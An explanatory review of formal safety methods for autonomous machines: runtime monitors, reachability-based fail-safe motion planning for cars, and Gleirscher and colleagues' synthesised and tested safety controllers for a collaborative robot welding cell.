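Other researchers had already obtained stronger guarantees for narrower problems, and the September 2017 paper discusses several of their methods. The most similar to Gleirscher's is *SMOF*, a safety monitoring framework for robots by Mathilde Machin and colleagues, which also starts from a hazard analysis. The engineer turns each hazard into an invariant, a condition that must always hold, such as a speed limit. The tool identifies the warning states that the robot must pass through before it can break the invariant, then searches for interventions in those states, such as braking.

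An acceptable set of rules must be safe, so that the robot can never reach a catastrophic state in the model, and permissive enough for the robot to do its job. SMOF checks both properties with a model checker. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, an overview from the French laboratory behind the method, lists applications to a manufacturing robot, an airport maintenance robot and a robot that feeds livestock. The 2017 driving model has no permissiveness requirement, so nothing in it would count against a controller that stops at every fault. However, SMOF searches for rules one invariant at a time and checks for conflicts afterwards, whereas a risk structure includes combinations of factors from the start.

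The thesis had left a different problem unsolved, which is that the model may be wrong. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) addresses this problem. An engineer first proves that a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings is safe. ModelPlex then uses the proof to derive a monitor that checks during operation whether the real system still behaves as the model allows.

Mitsch and Platzer's running example is a water tank. If *x* is the water level, *m* the maximum level and *ε* the longest time between two decisions by the controller, the inflow must not exceed (*m* − *x*)/*ε*. With the water one unit below the maximum and up to two seconds between decisions, the controller may choose an inflow of at most 0.5 units per second. The monitor checks this choice and also whether the measured water level is consistent with the model. If it isn't, perhaps because of a leaking valve,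 the monitor triggers a fallback action. The fallback is provably safe only if the real system's deviation from the model is bounded. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no guarantee is possible otherwise.

Gleirscher's driving model has no equations of motion, so a monitor could not use it to notice that the brakes are weaker than expected.

### Reachable sets, then and now

Reachability analysis computes all the states that a moving object could reach within a given time. It has become a leading way to prove that a planned manoeuvre is safe, partly through the work of Christian Pek and Matthias Althoff at Gleirscher's own university. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, let any planner propose a comfortable trajectory, then check it in each planning cycle:

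1. The software computes every place that other road users could occupy if they drive legally.
2. It finds the last point on the proposed trajectory from which the car could still escape.
3. From there, it plans a fail-safe trajectory to a state in which the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place.
4. If this succeeds, the car may follow the new plan up to that point. Otherwise it keeps to the fail-safe trajectory from the previous cycle.

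The car therefore always has a checked way out. It is guaranteed not to *cause* a collision, as long as its sensors detect obstacles as soon as they come into view. If a collision happens, the manufacturer can argue that somebody else broke the traffic rules.

*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) reports more than a hundred tests with a real BMW 7-series, some of them with simulated vehicles and pedestrians. The car executed only safe trajectories, even when the planner ignored other road users. These tests are much stronger evidence than a state count, although they cover a narrower set of dangers.

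Reachability still involves a trade-off between speed and caution. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) describes exact methods as too slow for complex scenes in real time, and approximate ones as prone to overestimate risk. A formula in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows why. After *τ* seconds, it extends a car's possible position by (*a*max − *a*min)/4 · *τ*² in each direction, plus half the car's length. If the car can accelerate or brake at 10 m/s², the region after five seconds extends about 127 metres ahead of and behind the predicted position. These bounds make nearly every object nearby look like a collision risk, so the paper uses bounds for typical driving.

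Using typical or lawful behaviour keeps the sets small, but the guarantee no longer covers people who drive badly. The same limit applies to *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), a planner for roads with hidden areas. It acts on an optimistic plan only if a safe fallback exists, and in practice it uses traffic rules to limit where others may go. Pek and Althoff found in recorded city traffic that their method did not make the car overly conservative, despite the general complaint about caution.

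Computation is becoming less of an obstacle. In *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026), Gould, Zhang and colleagues compute guaranteed reachable sets while the vehicle moves, without the computationally heavy preparation that an earlier method needed. Their method cut safety violations by more than 99 per cent in a racing simulation and drove a model racing car without crashes. Researchers also use reachability to constrain planners that are hard to analyse. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model proposes driving actions, and the car executes one only after reachability analysis has verified it, with a fail-safe plan as backup.

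These methods concern where vehicles can move. Gleirscher's model can also represent conditions that have no position on the road, such as a weak battery, a careless driver and a lost autopilot, and it can represent them all at once. In the second random trip, the car begins Level 4 driving with faults in primary power, the battery and the autopilot, in bad weather and with an obstacle ahead. A reachability planner could find a path around the obstacle, but that path is safe only if the steering and brakes still have enough power to follow it. Gleirscher considered reachability well suited to mitigating near-collisions, and wanted his own model to cover both such manoeuvres and actions that involve no movement, such as switching to a backup supply.

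## From the vehicle model to synthesised safety controllers

By September 2017, Gleirscher had a model of how driving can go wrong but no controller to act on it. His next steps were to treat driving as a Markov decision process and to have software synthesise the controller, or derive it from the model. Once a *policy* fixes which action to take in each state of such a process, only chance determines what happens next, so a program can calculate the probability of an accident. These steps took him about three years, and by then his main example was a factory robot.

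### A theory for machines in general

The German Research Foundation (DFG) funded the stage in between with grants GL 915/1-1 and 1-2. The title of DFG's project page, *Prüfbare Erreichung von prüfbar sichersten Zuständen autonomer Maschinen in seltenen Szenarien*, means roughly "verifiably reaching verifiably safest states of autonomous machines in rare scenarios". The project takes the idea of "safest states" from the work with Kugele, but covers autonomous machines of any kind rather than only vehicles. Gleirscher aimed to develop a formal framework in which engineers can model the hazards of a situation and verify the actions that reduce them.

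In a working paper of April 2019, Gleirscher set out a first version, which he described as a further development of his 2017 ideas. A designer can treat states that nobody has analysed as dangerous until someone clears them, or as acceptable until someone marks them as dangerous. Gleirscher chose the second option because the first can be too restrictive. His choice keeps the machine useful but leaves overlooked hazards unmarked.

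The journal version of 2021, with Radu Calinescu and Jim Woodcock, contains the proofs. One of them concerns teamwork. If F₁ and F₂ are two lists of risk factors and R(F) is the set of risk states for a list F, then:

*R(F₁ ∪ F₂) = R(F₁) ⊗ R(F₂)*

The operator ⊗ joins a state from one set with a state from the other if the two states agree on every factor they share. One team can therefore analyse the brakes and another the airbag, and combining their results gives the same risk states as a single team would get from one list of all the factors. The teams still have to work out how the brakes and the airbag affect each other.

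The 2017 mitigation order left many pairs of states unranked, so Gleirscher and colleagues defined two more orders. Their main theorem proves that each order extends the one before. The strongest can compare any two states. It assigns each factor an interval from its least to its worst expected severity, and each state the smallest interval that covers all its active factors. A state ranks at least as high as another if its interval lies lower on the severity scale or inside the other's interval.

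Together, these two conditions mean that the order compares only the worst cases. This improves on the risk priority of the NASA symposium paper, which used the *lowest* severity, but solving a problem does not lower a state's rank if the worst case stays the same. In the paper's example of a robot gripper, a slippery gripper has the interval 2 to 6 and excessive grip pressure has 3 to 8. A robot with both problems has the interval 2 to 8. If it stops the slipping, the interval becomes 3 to 8. The worst case is still 8, so the two states tie. Gleirscher and colleagues describe the order as linear, which should exclude ties between different intervals, but the printed definition allows this one.

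The stronger order also leaves the tunnel dilemma unresolved. Only active factors have a severity here, so it ranks driver assistance and a handover to the driver equally once either has mitigated the sensor fault.

The gripper example shows that the framework also works outside a car. A wet surface *causes* slipping, and the robot can respond by gripping harder. If the pressure gets too high, the robot has to limit it, and a new type of constraint records that limiting the pressure prevents the robot from dealing with the slip. Gleirscher and colleagues list nine types of constraint and estimate that their scheme allows more than 1,000, many of them redundant or useless.

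They also discuss the ethics of ranking states by severity. A machine that always picks the least severe outcome follows negative utilitarianism, and its estimates of harm may be wrong. They would prefer the machine to treat the preconditions of such dilemmas as risk factors and take precautions early.

### A robot, a welder and a person

In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020) moved from theory to synthesising a controller. Their only example is a British company's work cell, which the University of Sheffield replicated in its laboratory. An operator puts a workpiece on a bench, and a robot arm carries it to a spot welder, helps to weld it and brings it back. A range finder monitors the area around the welder, and a light barrier detects an arm reaching across the bench. In the existing cell, both sensors trigger an emergency stop.

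Gleirscher and Calinescu wanted more varied responses, after which work could resume. They used safety modes from the robot standard ISO 15066:

| Hazard | Response | Work resumes when |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and robot use the bench together | The robot stops but keeps its power | The operator has left the bench |
| Operator reaches onto the bench while the robot is elsewhere | The robot limits its force if it brings a workpiece | The operator has left the bench |
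| Operator enters the safeguarded area during work | The welder switches off and the robot adapts its speed to the operator's distance | The operator has left and acknowledged a notification |
| Operator comes close to the active welder | The welder switches off and the robot stops but keeps its power | The operator has left and someone has reset the cell |

They also modelled three accidents: a hard collision, a lighter touch by the robot, and an injury from welding sparks.

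The method has four steps:

1. **Model the process.** The engineer describes what the robot, welder and operator can do. Each action has a condition and an effect. For example, the robot can grab a workpiece only if it is at the bench and its gripper is empty. Locations are coarse, such as "in the cell" or "at the welding spot".
2. **Attach risk factors.** Each hazard or accident becomes a small transition system with phases, as in the vehicle model. The engineer adds probabilities for human error, sensor failure and injury.
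3. **Generate alternatives.** The engineer lists possible responses to each hazard, with scores for disruption, nuisance and effort. YAP turns them into commands that a controller could use.
4. **Select and verify.** PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic models, searches for a policy that does best on chosen criteria. The engineer then checks the policy for further properties, such as whether it handles every detected hazard and whether the cell can finish its work afterwards.

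In the third step, YAP uses a table of estimated changes in risk between modes to prevent one hazard's response from undoing another's. In the 2020 tool paper, Gleirscher scores a change from "stopped" to speed monitoring as −3, meaning that risk increases. If the response to a hazard is speed monitoring but the cell is already stopped, the controller therefore stays in the stopped mode. The engineer fills in the table by hand, so the scores reflect the engineer's judgement about which modes are safer.

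When the operator approaches the active welder, the range finder detects them in 95 per cent of cases. Under the policy that PRISM selected, the controller then stops the cell after the next work step and signals the operator to leave, and work resumes once the area is clear. In the other 5 per cent of cases, the controller does nothing because the range finder has not detected the operator.

### Guessed inputs

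The 5 per cent is an assumption, and so are the other probabilities. Gleirscher and Calinescu could not collect data from industry and had to make "best guesses". This is easy to see because two papers of the same year give different values for the same cell:

| Assumed probability | Synthesis paper | Tool paper |
|---|---|---|
| Operator enters when forbidden | 10% | 20% |
| Range finder misses the operator | 5% | 5% |
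| Injury near the welder if nobody deals with the hazard | 20% | 5% |
| All three together | 0.1% | 0.05% |

The last row is a rough multiplication that leaves out the rest of the process. It shows that the calculated accident risk can halve from one paper to the next without any change to the robot. The model can still help an engineer compare controllers under the same assumptions, but its output is not a forecast of injuries in the real cell.

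### What the evaluation measured

Gleirscher and Calinescu built seven versions of the model, each with one more hazard or accident than the last. For each version, they asked PRISM for policies that favoured one of three things: use of the safety controller's potential to reduce risk, productivity, or good scores for the controller's own effort and nuisance. The first two queries also favoured finishing the work. They then calculated the probability of reaching a safe state without an accident, starting from each state in which the controller had sensed a hazard. The table gives the average over these states, with the lowest value in brackets:

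| Latest addition | Risk states | Process states | Risk reduction | Productivity | Controller scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to welder | 3 | 322 | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| In safeguarded area | 5 | 930 | 66% (7%) | 88% (0%) | 98% (95%) |
| Welding sparks | 8 | 1,088 | 29% (0%) | 80% (0%) | 100% (100%) |
| Both at bench | 16 | 7,675 | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
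| Operator at bench | 36 | 21,281 | 100% (100%) | 71% (0%) | 100% (100%) |
| Robot touches operator | 50 | 21,965 | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Hard collision | 122 | 21,670 | 94% (0%) | 72% (0%) | 100% (100%) |

The method handled the size of the problem well. YAP took at most 162 milliseconds, and PRISM took less than a minute on a laptop. In the largest version, 122 risk states summarised 12,079 unsafe states of the process, which supports Gleirscher's argument for planning at the level of risk.

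A lowest safety value of 0 per cent means that from at least one sensed hazard, the policy is certain to lead to an accident. This happened under the productivity query in four of the seven versions, because a policy makes the choices of everyone in the cell. When PRISM maximises productivity, it may let the robot or the operator carry on working before the controller has dealt with the danger. The third query rewards only the controller's actions, so the controller acts first. Gleirscher and Calinescu justify this by arguing that a controller is usually much faster than a person. The 100 per cent figures depend on that assumption, and on the assumption that operators make mistakes but mean no harm.

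The results also depend on the starting point. The calculation begins once the controller has sensed a hazard, so it leaves out the case in which the range finder fails to detect the operator. The results rise from 29 to 100 per cent when a hazard is added to the model, which suggests that they are sensitive to details of the model or the chosen policy. When PRISM listed several policies, the experiment used only the first. Gleirscher and Calinescu acknowledge that a high figure does not prove that the controller is effective, because the other actors' choices contribute to the figure. They planned to use game theory, which can treat the controller and its surroundings as separate players.

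Unlike the vehicle theory, the method lets an engineer ask for the most productive controller whose expected risk stays below a chosen limit, much like the budget *b* of 2017. However, none of the three queries in the experiment included such a limit.

### The 2022 version

*Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) dealt with several of these problems. In its model, the controller and the other actors take turns, and the controller can step in after every physical action, so it no longer has to compete with the operator for the next move. Each risk factor also has more phases, so the model separates detecting a hazard, changing the safety mode, completing the response, removing the cause and returning to work.

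A second tool, EvoChecker, uses evolutionary search to try many controller designs. It can look for good designs and check safety requirements in one procedure, whereas the 2020 method needed two. It can also vary details such as the loudness of an alarm.

The team then translated the controller into code and ran it in a *digital twin*, a simulation that mirrors a physical system. They had wanted to use the real cell, but Covid restrictions limited access. They tested the code with randomised scenarios and checked the recorded events against properties they had already verified in the model. They report that the controller made the process more useful while keeping accidents rare. The tests ran actual code, so they are stronger evidence than a calculation on the model alone, but a simulated operator behaves as the programmers expect.

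One of the constraints implicitly assumes that there is only one operator. Gleirscher and colleagues specify that the hazards "operator close to the welder" and "operator and robot both at the bench" each prevent the other. This is correct for one operator, who can't be in two places at once, but with two operators both hazards could be present together, and the model would have no state for that.

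### What survived from the vehicle model

Most of the structure of the 2017 model is recognisable in the robot work:

| Vehicle model, 2017 | Work cell, 2020–22 |
|---|---|
| Driving situations, such as overtaking | Activities, such as welding |
| Causal factors with phases | Risk factors with the same phases, later refined |
| Constraints such as "requires" and "denies" | "Requires", "prevents" and constraints between mitigations |
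| YAP counts the reachable risk states | YAP also writes candidate controllers for PRISM or EvoChecker |
| No probabilities | Assumed probabilities of error, failure and injury |
| No cost for stopping too often | Scores for productivity, disruption and nuisance |

The safety modes were also new, and they made the problem easier because a robot arm is usually safe once it stops, while a car that stops in a tunnel may not be.

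Gleirscher was now working with Calinescu at the University of York and with roboticists at Sheffield on a project called CSI:Cobot. The Lloyd's Register Foundation now funded the work through the Assuring Autonomy International Programme.

### Testing the code

PRISM verifies a model, not the code that runs on the machine. A mistake in the code generator could turn a correct policy into a faulty controller, and proving such a generator correct is hard, perhaps infeasible. Gleirscher and Peleska (2021) therefore added a testing stage in *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems*. By then, Gleirscher had joined Peleska, his thesis examiner, in Bremen. DFG's account of the research foundation project includes a plan to work with a Bremen software company to derive test models from risk structures.

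YAP turns the selected controller into C++ code and a simpler *test reference*, a state machine that specifies the correct output for each input in each risk state. The testers group inputs that satisfy the same conditions and take one example from each group. An established algorithm, the H-Method, then selects the input sequences to test. The testers run these sequences on the code and compare its outputs with those the reference specifies.

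Ordinary tests can reveal faults in a program but cannot show that it has none. A *complete* test suite can show that a program has no faults, under certain assumptions. One is that the code has no more internal states than the reference, since otherwise it could behave correctly for a hundred inputs and switch to a faulty state on the next. Another is that the code uses the same conditions as the reference, so that one input can represent all inputs that satisfy the same conditions. The testers check both assumptions by analysing the source code. If the assumptions hold and the code passes every test, this amounts to a proof that the code and the reference behave identically.

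Because the testing equipment can also be wrong, Gleirscher and Peleska propose inserting deliberate faults into the code and confirming that the tests catch every fault that changes the behaviour. They present the approach as work in progress, with the robot cell as a proof of concept.

A complete test suite is a considerable improvement on Gleirscher's hazard-based tests of 2011 because it detects any deviation from the reference, including those that nobody linked to a hazard. But the reference comes from the same world model as the controller. If that model omits a second operator, the code will pass every test even though it was not designed to handle one.

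### Back to the driver

Gleirscher returned to cars in *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (2021). The paper concerns the weak point of the tunnel example, the driver's readiness to take over. It proposes a loop that monitors the driver, analyses the data, plans a response and carries it out. The new part is a method for synthesising the controller that plans the response and chooses which alerts to give. The analysis was to use DeepTake, a program that predicts how a driver will take over.

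This is a much smaller task than the one Gleirscher and Kugele had set themselves, because the controller manages the driver's attention and does not have to find the safest possible state for the whole car. The researchers still had to complete the analysis part of the method, find out whether the synthesis could handle larger numbers of alerts and speed levels, and test the whole system in a driving simulator. Without simulator results, they could not show that the alerts kept drivers more attentive. They also wanted controllers that adapt to individual drivers or tolerate differences between them.

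Other follow-up work continued in manufacturing. Gleirscher and Calinescu, in *Verification of deciding requirements*, turned the experience from CSI:Cobot into practical guidance for engineers, which they expected to suit other fields with similar characteristics. Stefanakos, Calinescu and Douthwaite (2022), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*, used probabilistic model checking to synthesise a controller for a robot that moves around a prototype manufacturing cell beside a human operator. The study extends the approach to a mobile robot, but it is not an independent test because Calinescu and Douthwaite had both worked on the welding cell.
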